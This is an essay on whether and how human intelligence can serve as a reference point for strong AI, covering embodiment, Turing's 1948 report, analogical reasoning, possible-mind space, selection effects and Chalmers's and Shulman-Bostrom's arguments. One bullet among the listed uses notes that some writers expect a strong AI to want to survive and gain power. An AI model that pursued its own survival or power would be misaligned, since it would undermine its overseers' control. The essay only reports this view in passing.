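# Human Intelligence as a Reference Point for Strong AI

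## Strong AI and the human example

Strong AI is a machine with general intelligence at or above the human level. Writers on AI often use the human example to argue that strong AI is possible, to say what it would have to do, to test for it and to guess how it would behave. They use humans because they are the best-studied example of an intelligence that can take on almost any task. The same brain can learn to cook, keep accounts and prove theorems. But humans are also animals that need food, have a long evolutionary past and spend years growing up, none of which is true of a program in a data centre. Researchers and philosophers disagree about how far conclusions drawn from humans apply to such a program, or to the perfectly rational agents of economic theory.

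### The terms

Much of the literature calls strong AI "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, and defines it in many ways. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues note in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that the AI researcher Nils Nilsson wrote of "strong AI" and "human-level artificial intelligence" before the term AGI caught on. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" differently, to mean the claim that a computer running the right program literally has a mind.

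General intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of situations, including new ones. This definition is based on the work of Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI theorists who surveyed some seventy informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that perceives and acts. Novelty matters as much as range. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* rules out skill in "one fixed and known environment", so a program that plays perfect chess and does nothing else does not qualify. The definition does not mention humans, so it leaves open whether they have general intelligence and how much, and some people think they do not have it.

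An idealised agent is a mathematical model of a perfect chooser, free of the limits of any real body or brain. The economists' version is "economic man", who always picks the best option open to him. Herbert Simon complained in 1955 that no organism chooses like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he wanted a theory that fits the information and computing power that organisms, "including man", actually possess. AI theory also has an idealised agent. Legg and Hutter turned their definition into a formula that adds up an agent's performance over every environment a computer could simulate, giving simpler ones more weight. They left limits on time and memory out of the definition, and called adding them "either superfluous, or wrong". According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), the highest scorer is AIXI, a theoretical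 agent Hutter had devised, which no real computer could run in full.

People have limited time, memory and attention, unlike AIXI. They also have bodies, unlike a language model (a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to carry out tasks). So an argument that generalizes from people to machines can fail for AIXI and succeed for a language model, or the other way round.

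### Three facts about humans

The objection that humans are embodied animals shaped by their environment conflates three facts: humans have bodies, they evolved, and each of them grows up in a culture. Different abilities depend on each of these facts.

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) defines an embodied system as one that acts on its own and stays in a loop with its surroundings. It takes in signals through sensors and changes things through actuators, which are muscles in an animal and motors in a robot. A living body also has needs, such as food, that it must meet to survive. Joe Paton, a neuroscientist who contributed a statement to the same work, picks cracking an egg and separating the yolk from the white as a goal for future robots. This task depends on having a body, because someone could recite the method perfectly and still be unable to do it without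 hands or something like them.

Seeing is the best example of an ability that evolution has made feel effortless to people. A person opens their eyes and sees separate objects at various distances, with no sense of having worked anything out. Pothos and Widdows point out in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to tune visual perception, but only some hundreds of thousands for the abilities peculiar to our species. The effort people feel in doing a task is a poor guide to how hard it is for a computer. Goldfeder and colleagues mention Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers struggle with things people find easy, such as moving about, and do much better at things people find hard, such as chess.

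Science is a product of culture. Pothos and Widdows trace scientific achievement to "communities of knowledge", a term they take from other psychologists, in which written language lets one person build on the work of thousands of others. Evolution alone cannot account for this, because writing is only about five thousand years old, and a child who grows up where nobody writes will not learn to read, despite having much the same brain as anyone else.

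Humans have a body, a long evolutionary history and a culture, but these three things don't always occur together. An octopus has the first two but hardly any culture, because it grows up alone. A factory robot has a body, of a sort, but no ancestors. A language model has neither a body nor ancestors, but nearly everything it learns from is a product of human culture, so in that respect it is closer to people than an octopus is.

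Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answer the claim that intelligence requires a body by pointing to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. In a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Will Conner objected that Hawking was still an embodied human being. Conner is right, and Hawking also had an evolved brain, a good education and a childhood in which he walked and talked like other children. His case shows that a person can lose most movement as an adult and keep their intelligence, but it leaves open whether a mind could develop without ever having a body.

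### Turing's choice in 1948

The question of the body is as old as AI research. The British mathematician Alan Turing took it up in *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), a report for the National Physical Laboratory that was first published in 1968. According to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, the report is one of two forerunners of his 1950 paper, which introduced the imitation game, now known as the Turing test.

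Turing considered two ways to build a thinking machine. One was to replace a man part by part with machinery: television cameras for eyes, microphones for ears, loudspeakers, wheels, motorised devices for handling things, and an electronic brain. With the technology of the day, the machine would be enormous even if the brain stayed in one place and controlled the body remotely. It would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, and Turing thought this would put ordinary citizens in serious danger. It would also still have no experience of food, sex or sport. He thought this was probably the "sure" way to make a thinking machine, but far too slow and impractical to try.

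His other plan was to build a brain "more or less without a body", with organs of sight, speech and hearing at most. Such a brain would need something to think about, and Turing proposed five fields:

- games such as chess, noughts and crosses, bridge and poker
- the learning of languages
- the translation of languages
- cryptography
- mathematics

He liked games and cryptography best on practical grounds, because they require little contact with the outside world. A chess machine needs only some way to see the board and some way to announce its moves. Translation and mathematics seemed to him nearly as good, provided the mathematics kept away from diagrams. Learning a language would be the most impressive of the five, since it is the most human, but he doubted that it was feasible. It seemed to him to depend "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion". (Language models have since learned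 to write fluently from text, with no locomotion at all.)

Turing gave up the body for reasons of cost, size and public safety. These reasons don't imply that a body is irrelevant to thought, and his description of copying a whole person as the "sure" method suggests that he saw the risk in leaving the body out. A whole person is the one design already known to work, so builders who copy it need not know which parts matter. Anyone who builds only a brain risks leaving out something that thought requires. Even Turing's roaming machine would have had senses and wheels but no hunger, so it might have learned a good deal about the world without wanting anything.

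Turing also saw that an artificial brain would need an education, whether or not it had a body. Elsewhere in the report he argued that an isolated man develops no intellectual power, and that people have to spend their first twenty years or so learning the techniques of others.

### The closest known case, or a special case

People who use humans as a reference point for strong AI usually start from the lack of a better example. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls humans "the only existing example of general intelligence" and bases its definition on a theory of human mental abilities that psychologists drew from more than a century of test results. It seems sensible to base tests for general intelligence in machines on the creatures in which nearly everyone already recognises it. There is also reason to expect that what we learn from humans will apply to machines.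 Blake Richards, another contributor to *NeuroAI and Beyond*, compares brains and AI systems to birds and aeroplanes, which both have to deal with lift and friction, whatever they are made of. He argues that any intelligent system similarly has to control its behaviour, represent its surroundings and solve the problem of credit assignment, which means working out which of its earlier steps led to a success or a failure. If so, humans show one way to solve problems that a machine will also face.

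Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, think that human intelligence is specialized rather than general. In their view, evolution made people good at what helped them survive, and people mistook those skills for general intelligence. They consider the usual reasoning circular because people define "general" by what humans can do and then conclude that humans are general. Their favourite example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, whom ordinary chess software beats with ease. They say that Carlsen is good only by human standards and that humans are bad at chess. People do not notice most such gaps because they never had the missing abilities. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, rejects this view and calls brains "extremely general".

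I do not think that the two positions contradict each other as flatly as their defenders suggest.

Human intelligence can be the closest known case to strong AI and still be very different from it. Someone who had only seen birds fly would know that flight was possible but not whether it required wings, feathers or a beating heart. With only one well-known example, it is easy to mistake one of its features for a requirement. Pothos and Widdows make this mistake with embodiment. They think that nobody can understand human intelligence without the body, but they also want a general notion of intelligence that covers agents with other bodies or with none. Yet they list embodiment among the four elements that intelligence requires, which would exclude agents without bodies.

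### What people use the example for

Five uses of the human example come up again and again.

- Proving possibility: brains are physical things and they produce general intelligence, so perhaps a machine could produce it too.
- Deciding whether a body is needed: Fellous and colleagues observe that the only intelligent agents everyone agrees on have bodies, and hypothesise that general intelligence requires one.
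- Defining intelligence: Hendrycks and colleagues set the bar for AGI at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.
- Measuring it: researchers give people and machines the same tests and compare the scores.
- Predicting motives: people want to survive and to gain power over their surroundings, and some writers expect a strong AI to want the same.

A single argument can shift between these uses unnoticed. Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". When critics object that a machine without a body falls short, Chen and colleagues call the objection anthropocentric. Daniel Story, another commenter on the Daily Nous page, found this puzzling because the definition was itself anthropocentric. If controlling one's limbs is a cognitive task that humans perform, he pointed out, a machine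 without limbs fails by the standard that Chen and colleagues chose. They could answer that moving a limb is not a cognitive task. Hendrycks and colleagues openly take this approach, leaving motor skills and touch out of their definition because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and actuators. That is consistent, but it assumes that the mind can be separated from the body in this way, which Fellous and colleagues dispute.

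## How to check an argument from humans to machines

Arguments from humans to machines are arguments by analogy. Paul Bartha describes their usual form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013): two things are alike in some known ways, one has a further feature, and so the other plausibly has it too. Both good and absurd arguments take this form, and according to Bartha, nobody has found an acceptable rule for telling them apart. But philosophers have found questions that expose many of the bad ones, and these questions work well on arguments about AI.

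### Why counting similarities fails

The obvious method is to count how many known properties humans and machines share. John Stuart Mill thought that two things which agree in nine out of ten known properties have a 90% chance of agreeing in any other. People often argue about AI in this way, though without the figures. One side lists what brains and neural networks share, such as simple units whose connections change with learning, and the other lists what a network lacks, such as hormones, sleep and a childhood.

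Bartha sees two serious flaws in Mill's method. First, nobody knows how to count properties. Lacking a body could be one difference, or four if hands, eyes, hunger and pain are counted separately. Second, whoever draws up the list has usually taken a side, so an advocate of the analogy emphasizes the similarities and a critic emphasizes the differences.

Some similarities weaken the conclusion of an analogy, so to judge one, we have to know how each shared feature affects the conclusion. For example, one might argue that simple life may exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today. But it was more likely to support life then, because freezing temperatures make life harder.

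Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, built this idea into a theory in 1966. She set out an analogy as a table with a column for each of the two things. Turing's doubt that a brain without a body could learn a language would look like this:

| | A person | A brain without a body |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in other people's language | Yes | Yes |
| Senses and moves among the things that words name | Yes | No |
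| Learns to use the language | Yes | ? |

Reading across shows where the person and the machine are alike, but it matters more which of the first two rows explains the third within the person's column. Hesse required this connection to be causal. She also rejected any analogy in which the second thing turns out to lack something essential to the first. Physicists once modelled heat conduction on fluid flow. By Hesse's standard, they should have dropped the comparison when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to the theory of fluids.

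Bartha thinks these requirements are broadly right but too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and smell of sulphur. He guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to points, but they occurred together so reliably in the laboratory that the guess was worth testing. Bartha adds that what counts as essential depends on the conclusion. A machine's lack of a stomach matters a great deal to whether it will feel hungry, but not to whether it can play chess.

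His own account has two conditions. The shared features must be clearly connected, in the known case, to the feature that the argument infers. There must also be no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the new case.

### Five steps

Bartha's conditions lead to a check in five steps.

1. Name the property that the argument infers.
2. Name the human feature that supposedly produces it.
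3. Ask whether the machine has that feature, or some other route to the same property.
4. Look for cases where the feature and the property come apart.
5. Ask how people came to know of the cases they rely on.

The five steps list facts to look for, and someone who follows them all with the wrong facts will still get the wrong answer. John Norton, another philosopher of science, doubts that any general scheme can show that an analogy is sound, because he thinks each good analogy depends on particular facts about the things compared.

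To check Turing's doubt, we must first specify the property, because writing fluent English is different from knowing what the words refer to. If the property is fluency, the human feature is a life spent sensing and moving among the things that words name. A language model has had no such life, but it can become fluent by training on an enormous amount of text. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) argues that this training can teach much more than fluency. On this view, language is a compressed description of the world that many minds have worked on over time, so a powerful enough learner can recover from it many of the concepts and causal relations that human thought depends on.

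The feature and the property can each occur without the other. Dogs sense and move about among people who talk to them all day, but they never learn to talk. Language models write fluently even though they have never moved. Turing could not have known of the second case, because every fluent speaker he had met had a human body.

His doubt was about something a machine would lack, and such arguments need more support than arguments that a machine will share a human trait. To show that a machine will share a trait, it is enough to show that some feature produces the trait in people, that the machine also has that feature, and that nothing in the machine prevents the same result. To show that a machine will lack the trait, one must show that nothing else could produce it. Studying people is a poor way to do that, because they all acquire the trait in much the same way.

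The human feature an argument relies on can also be a limitation. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) argues that parts of human thinking must come from the restrictions of human biology, such as small memories, slow processing and narrow senses. It therefore separates how capable a system is from how closely its constraints resemble human ones. For example, people write things down partly because they forget. A machine with ample memory might plan a long project just as well without making notes, so the lack of notes would not show that it had no plan.

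### The space of possible minds

It is hard to find cases where features come apart when the only well-studied general intelligence is one species. Some writers fill the gap with minds that do not exist yet. The philosopher Aaron Sloman gave them a phrase for this in 1984, in a paper called "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". Murray Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, explains that the space takes in the minds that have arisen on Earth, extraterrestrial ones, those that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, tried to describe the space mathematically. He began by equating all minds with software, and proved that there are infinitely many of them. (Anyone who thinks that a mind needs a body will object to the first step.)

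Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, made the best-known use of the idea in a 2008 essay, *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*. On his map of possible minds, all humans fit into a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ very much. Two AI designs, he wrote, might be less alike than a person and a petunia. He argued that about two to the power of a trillion minds could be specified in a trillion bits or less, so a claim that all minds do something, or that none do, has that many chances to be false. He concluded that people should resist making either kind of claim.

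"General intelligence requires a body" is a claim about all minds of a certain kind, so Yudkowsky's warning against generalizing about all possible minds applies to it. But the huge number of possible mind designs counts against a rule only if some of those designs could break it. No design, for example, lets a mind send a message faster than light. If intelligence needed a body for some equally deep reason, every intelligent design would have one, however many designs were possible. Yudkowsky's advice to work out what a mind will do from its particular makeup, rather than by imagining yourself in its place, is more useful.

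We also can't infer from the size of the space which minds engineers will build. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* repeats the argument with a billion yes-or-no design choices, and allows that one can still ask what most designs would be like. But claims about "most" designs require a way to weight them. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nora Belrose asked how anyone had established a measure on the space that was not "totally arbitrary". Nearly all minds are very strange if every possible program counts equally, but most may be quite familiar if each is weighted by how likely a company is to build it. Belrose also suggested that systems that learn from similar data might end up with similar concepts, much as unrelated animals have evolved similar bodies.

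Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, expects real systems to fill only a small corner of the space of possible minds. He argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that machine learning works in ways fairly similar to human learning, and that the systems learn mostly from text that humans wrote. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, puts more weight on the differences. His November 2025 post *The space of minds* describes animal intelligence as a single point, or a little cloud, in a large space. Evolution shaped animals for survival, while companies shape language models to imitate text, complete tasks and please users. In an interview that Willison quotes on his weblog, Karpathy said that developers are building "ghosts or spirits" and not animals. But he grants that the models remain rooted in human intelligence through the human writing they are trained on.

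Pope and Karpathy can both be right, because they describe different properties. A model that learns from human text will probably pick up many human concepts, because the text is full of them. It has no comparable reason to pick up traits that animals evolved because they lived in constant danger. Karpathy's example is even ability. An animal that fails at any vital task may die, so evolution favours animals that are at least passable at everything they need to do. A language model is under no such pressure, and it can be brilliant at one task and hopeless at an easier, related one. For a time, language models were notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". So it is risky to argue that a machine that can do a hard task must also be able to do an easy one, as any person could, because the machine hasn't been under the pressure that made people's abilities so even.

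### The argument that every known intelligence has a body

Fellous and colleagues support their hypothesis that general intelligence requires a body partly by noting that every agreed example of general intelligence has one. They call humans and animals "proofs by existence" that embodiment may play a crucial role. Bing Brunton, a biologist who contributed a statement to the same work, makes the same argument. But a proof by existence shows only that something is possible, so examples with bodies, however many, can't show whether intelligence can exist without one.

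The argument has problems at several steps of the check. Fellous and colleagues describe intelligence broadly, as adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a changing environment. Many animals clearly have intelligence in this sense, but the description almost requires a body, since only organisms reproduce. It also differs from the property in dispute, which is the ability to reach many kinds of goals.

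The human feature, having a body, is also less definite than it sounds. Their definition of an embodied system includes simulated ones, so a creature that learns to walk inside a physics simulator counts as having a body. If a simulated body is enough, strong AI might need a body but not a physical one.

They also point to a continuity between the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees and the more advanced behaviour of humans. These animals have very different bodies, which suggests that no particular body is essential. But they all have bodies, so comparing them cannot show what happens without one, just as studying only patients who took a drug cannot show whether it cures headaches.

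The main problem is how people came to know of these cases. Nick Bostrom's *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* repeats an example that the physicist Arthur Eddington used in 1939. If a fishing net has holes that let small fish through, the catch will contain only large fish, however many small ones there are in the water, so we can learn very little about the smallest fish from it. Evolution is like that net. It works on living things that reproduce, and living things have bodies, so it could never have produced an intelligence without a body, even if such an intelligence is possible.

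Considering only agreed examples of general intelligence adds another selection effect. Even if a language model were generally intelligent, it would not count as an agreed example until the people who doubt it changed their minds. As long as enough people insist that general intelligence requires a body, every agreed example will have one.

Matthew Kotzen reports in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* that most philosophers think people should reason from all their evidence, which often includes how they collected it, but disagree about how to do this. The disagreement matters for the fine-tuning argument, which infers a designer from the fact that the physical constants suit life. Elliott Sober treats the fishing example and fine-tuning as the same kind of selection effect, whereas Kotzen argues that the usual objection based on selection effects fails against fine-tuning. Their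 dispute is about evidence that nobody would exist to observe if it were different. The argument about bodies does not depend on who exists to observe the evidence, since evolution would produce only creatures with bodies in any case.

### The same argument in numbers

Suppose someone gives a probability of 50% to the hypothesis that general intelligence requires a body. They then learn that every evolved intelligence has one. Because evolution produces only creatures with bodies, this observation has a probability of 1 whether or not the hypothesis is true.

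Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. The revised probability is the starting probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Here that is 0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5, so the probability stays at 50%, and discovering a thousand more intelligent species would not change it.

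Engineers can build things that evolution cannot, so a system without a body could change the 50% probability that a body is necessary for general intelligence. Suppose the probability that such a system passes a broad test of general intelligence is 0.1 if a body is necessary and 0.6 if it is not. The first probability is above 0 because a system might pass without being generally intelligent, perhaps because it has seen similar questions before. The second is below 1 because builders might fail even at something possible. If a system passes, the probability that a body is necessary falls from 50% to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.30), or about 14%.

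These figures are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. The table shows what happens to the same 50% under other assumptions.

| What people observe | Probability if a body is necessary | Probability if it is not | New probability that a body is necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every evolved intelligence has a body | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| A system without a body passes a broad test | 0.1 | 0.6 | 14% |
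| A system without a body passes a narrow test | 0.5 | 0.6 | 45% |
| A system without a body fails the broad test | 0.9 | 0.4 | 69% |

The dispute is therefore about the test rather than evolution. Someone who thinks the test was narrow, or that the system had practised on it, will raise the 0.1 and hardly change their mind when the system passes. If they instead think the test covered nearly everything an intelligent agent can do, they will lower the 0.1 and change their mind more than they would have at 0.1.

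Failed attempts to build intelligent machines without bodies are also evidence. If a body is unnecessary, engineers might have succeeded without one by now, so every serious attempt that fails makes it somewhat more likely that a body is necessary. These failures support that hypothesis better than any number of animal examples like the octopus, although they have nothing to do with evolution and become weaker evidence as machines improve.

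People who think intelligence needs a body have another reply. Fellous and colleagues distinguish "simulated" general intelligence, which they say language models may already be showing, from "actual" general intelligence, and suggest that embodiment may be the key to moving from one to the other. If a simulated intelligence could pass any test as easily as an actual one, then a model is just as likely to pass or fail whether or not a body is necessary, and neither result should change the 50%. People who dismiss a language model's successes for this reason therefore can't use its failures as evidence that it needs a body.

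The hypothesis is still worth testing. Bartha writes that calling an idea plausible can mean either that it is probable to some degree or that it deserves investigation. Brunton writes only that it is "reasonable to hypothesize" that embodiment may be a necessary path to intelligence. Everything we agree is intelligent has a body, and that is a fair reason to test whether bodies matter, just as Franklin's list was a fair reason to put up a metal rod.

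## Using humans to show that strong AI is possible

The existence of people shows that intelligence is physically possible, though not that it requires a body. Many writers on AI draw the stronger conclusion that engineers will be able to build something equally intelligent. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gives two arguments for this, one about copying the brain and one about matching what evolution did. He states the premises of each, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

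Both arguments conclude that there will be AI "before long, absent defeaters". Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to build other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to try.

### Copying a brain

The emulation argument has three premises.

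1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts follow laws and interact in lawful ways. Every other organ seems to be a machine in this sense, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce a person's approximate patterns of behaviour. He thinks people will achieve this because a simulation can match physical processes as closely as one likes, and because neuroscience and computing keep advancing. An emulation would count as AI almost by definition, since it would behave roughly as a person does.

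Several well-known critics of AI reject one premise or another. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that AI need not be an ordinary computer, and that if the brain uses such processes, engineers could build a device that uses them too. Searle and the philosopher Ned Block object that a perfect emulation might still have no mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, because a machine that acted superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. He takes more seriously the possibility that something nonphysical, which nobody can copy, affects what people do, but he finds little evidence for this.

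Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, dispute the step from physics to simulation. They argue that human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, and that this makes artificial general intelligence mathematically impossible. But a model can fail to predict a system and still behave like it. Nobody can forecast the weather on a given day next year, yet a climate model can produce realistic weather for decades. An emulation likewise has to behave as a person might, which is easier than predicting what a particular person will do. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that coping with an open-ended world is much harder than producing plausible weather. That may be so, but their conclusion follows only if coping with such a world is impossible for a machine.

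The emulation argument supports the claim that AI is possible much more strongly than the claim that it will arrive within centuries. A simulation may be as accurate as one likes in principle, yet require more resources than anyone will ever have. The philosopher Jerry Fodor remarked that "possible in principle bakes no bread", and that flying pigs are possible in principle too.

A working brain emulation would also leave open whether a mind could develop without ever having a body, as Hawking's case does. The copied brain would come from someone who had grown up with a body, among other people, and the emulation would start with everything that person had learned.

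### Matching what evolution did

Chalmers's evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, so people can do it too before long. Evolution has no foresight and no understanding of what it is making. Engineers have both, so they should be much faster.

In 1976, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people mastered it. He thought the existence of intelligent animals should give us "great confidence" that we can build intelligent machines "in short order".

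An opponent can reply that evolution may have needed enormous luck to produce intelligence. Chalmers therefore adds that evolution produced it "mechanically and nonmiraculously", and he counts extraordinary luck as a kind of miracle. This addition makes it more plausible that engineers could match evolution. But anyone who uses the argument now has to know that evolution was not extraordinarily lucky, and it is hard to see how they could learn that from a single planet.

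In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examined two ways engineers might use evolution to build AI. One is to rerun evolution on a computer. They estimated that all the animals alive at one time have about 10²⁵ neurons, some 10²⁴ of them in insects. Simulating a billion years of such brains in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how much detail each neuron needs. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10¹⁶. Computing power was growing tenfold every 6.7 years, so a century of growth at that pace would bring it only to about the bottom of the range. Engineers could need far less computation than this, because much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether the reduction would be a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

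The other way is to treat evolution's success as a sign that the problem is fairly easy, whatever method engineers use. This assumes that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to find, and that engineers can solve any problem that was not extremely hard for evolution. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the second assumption is optimistic about engineers, which needs its own evidence. Someone optimistic enough does not need the evolutionary argument, because they already expect engineers to solve problems that evolution could not.

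### Why every civilisation finds that intelligence evolved

Their main objection is to the assumption that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce. Suppose the universe has 10²² planets with life. Intelligence might arise on one in a hundred of them, giving 10²⁰ intelligent species, or on one in 10²⁰, giving only a hundred. In both cases, every intelligent species would find that evolution had produced intelligence on its own planet.

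This is a selection effect, like Eddington's fishing net, but unlike in the argument about bodies, it matters here who is there to observe the evidence. Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and Shulman and Bostrom use a thought experiment to compare two rules. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone who knows all this discovers that they are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

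Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly picked from all the observers in some group, such as all intelligent beings. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails. For someone in those rooms, heads is therefore a hundred times as likely as tails, with a probability of 100/101, or about 99%.

The Self-Indication Assumption adds that a person's own existence is evidence that there are many observers. Before checking the room number, the person should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads, because tails would create a hundred times as many people. Learning that the room number is low then raises the odds of heads by the same factor, which brings the probability of heads back to 50%.

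The rules also lead to different conclusions about the planets. Suppose someone initially thinks intelligence is equally likely to be common (one planet in a hundred) or rare (one in 10²⁰).

| Question | Self-Sampling Assumption alone | With the Self-Indication Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Did the coin land heads, given a room from 1 to 10? | About 99% | 50% |
| Is intelligence common, given that it evolved here? | 50% | Almost 100% |

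With self-sampling alone, the fact that we evolved isn't evidence about whether intelligence is common or rare, because all intelligent beings would make the same observation either way. With self-indication, common intelligence becomes 10¹⁸ times as likely as rare intelligence, because there would be 10¹⁸ times as many species like ours if intelligence were common.

People who accept self-indication therefore need almost no further evidence for the main assumption of the evolutionary argument. Shulman and Bostrom worry that this is too easy. In their example, the rare case is that intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Someone using self-indication should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that rare, even if all the other evidence favoured its being that rare by a trillion trillion to one. The rule also implies that anyone who gives any probability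 above zero to there being infinitely many people like themselves must be certain that there are. It seems unwise to base a forecast about engineering on a rule that settles so much without any fossil evidence.

### Crows, octopuses and the age of the Earth

Fossils and living animals are important evidence for those who use self-sampling alone. The selection effect guarantees that observers will find every step that led to their own species, but not that any of those steps happened twice. If an ability also evolved in animals outside our line of ancestors, that is evidence that it is fairly easy to evolve.

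The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was something like a tiny worm, with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows, whose ancestors parted from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves. Shulman and Bostrom mention a captive crow named Betty who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Coombs and Trestman (2025) proposed in *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution of brains and cognition* that complex brains and cognition evolved independently in vertebrates, in octopuses and their relatives, and in arthropods, which include insects.

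These cases are good evidence that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to a clever animal without extraordinary luck. They are much weaker evidence about the steps before and after that. All these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, so if neurons evolved by extraordinary luck, they all shared it. No other living animal has reached human-level intelligence, which might be because it is hard to reach, or because the first species to reach it takes over the planet and leaves no room for a second. Crow brains might also work in a way that cannot develop any further, much as a chess program can beat everyone at chess without being a step towards anything else.

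Shulman and Bostrom consider when intelligence evolved in Earth's history. Life here has perhaps another billion years before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable, so intelligence arrived rather late. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that this suggests intelligence is hard to evolve. There is no reason to expect the time intelligence typically takes to evolve to match the lifetime of a star, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we would expect to have appeared early. It is therefore probably much longer, in which case most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves.

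The same dates limit how many difficult steps there can have been. A step counts as hard here if it would usually take longer than the planet's whole habitable period. On planets that complete all their hard steps in time, the steps tend to be spread evenly, with a similar gap left over at the end. A final gap of about a billion years is consistent with a handful of hard steps. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21% of the planets that succeed would have finished as early as Earth did. If the gaps are hundreds of millions of years long, there was probably no more than one hard step in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

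This rules out a long series of lucky breaks, but not a single very unlikely step, which would leave much the same dates. It also matters which step required the luck. If the hard part was the first living cell, intelligence could be extremely rare in the universe and still fairly easy to engineer, because computers don't need cells. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that self-sampling gives the evolutionary argument moderate support at most. That seems right, and most of the support concerns the evolution from worm-level to crow-level intelligence.

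### The claim that learning from people is intractable

Engineers currently build AI mainly by training it on data, much of which people produced. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that this method cannot produce human-like cognition in any realistic amount of time. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation, and so that a machine could do it in principle, but they deny that anyone could find the right program by learning from examples.

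They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program, within a length limit, that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. If there are ten possible behaviours and people might show two of them in a given situation, her program must choose one of those two slightly more than 20% of the time. She does not have to find such a program on every attempt, as long as her chance of finding one is not negligible.

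The proof works by contradiction and uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples, each pairing a string of ones and zeros with a single one or zero as its answer. The solver is promised that either some short, fast program gets every answer right or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and must say which is true. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method. The solver could run it on these examples and test the resulting program on new ones to see whether it beat chance, which would solve the puzzle quickly. But computer scientists have good reason to think that nothing can solve it quickly, so Dr. Ingenia cannot have a fast method.

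van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI made in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human but goes wrong in a vast number of situations.

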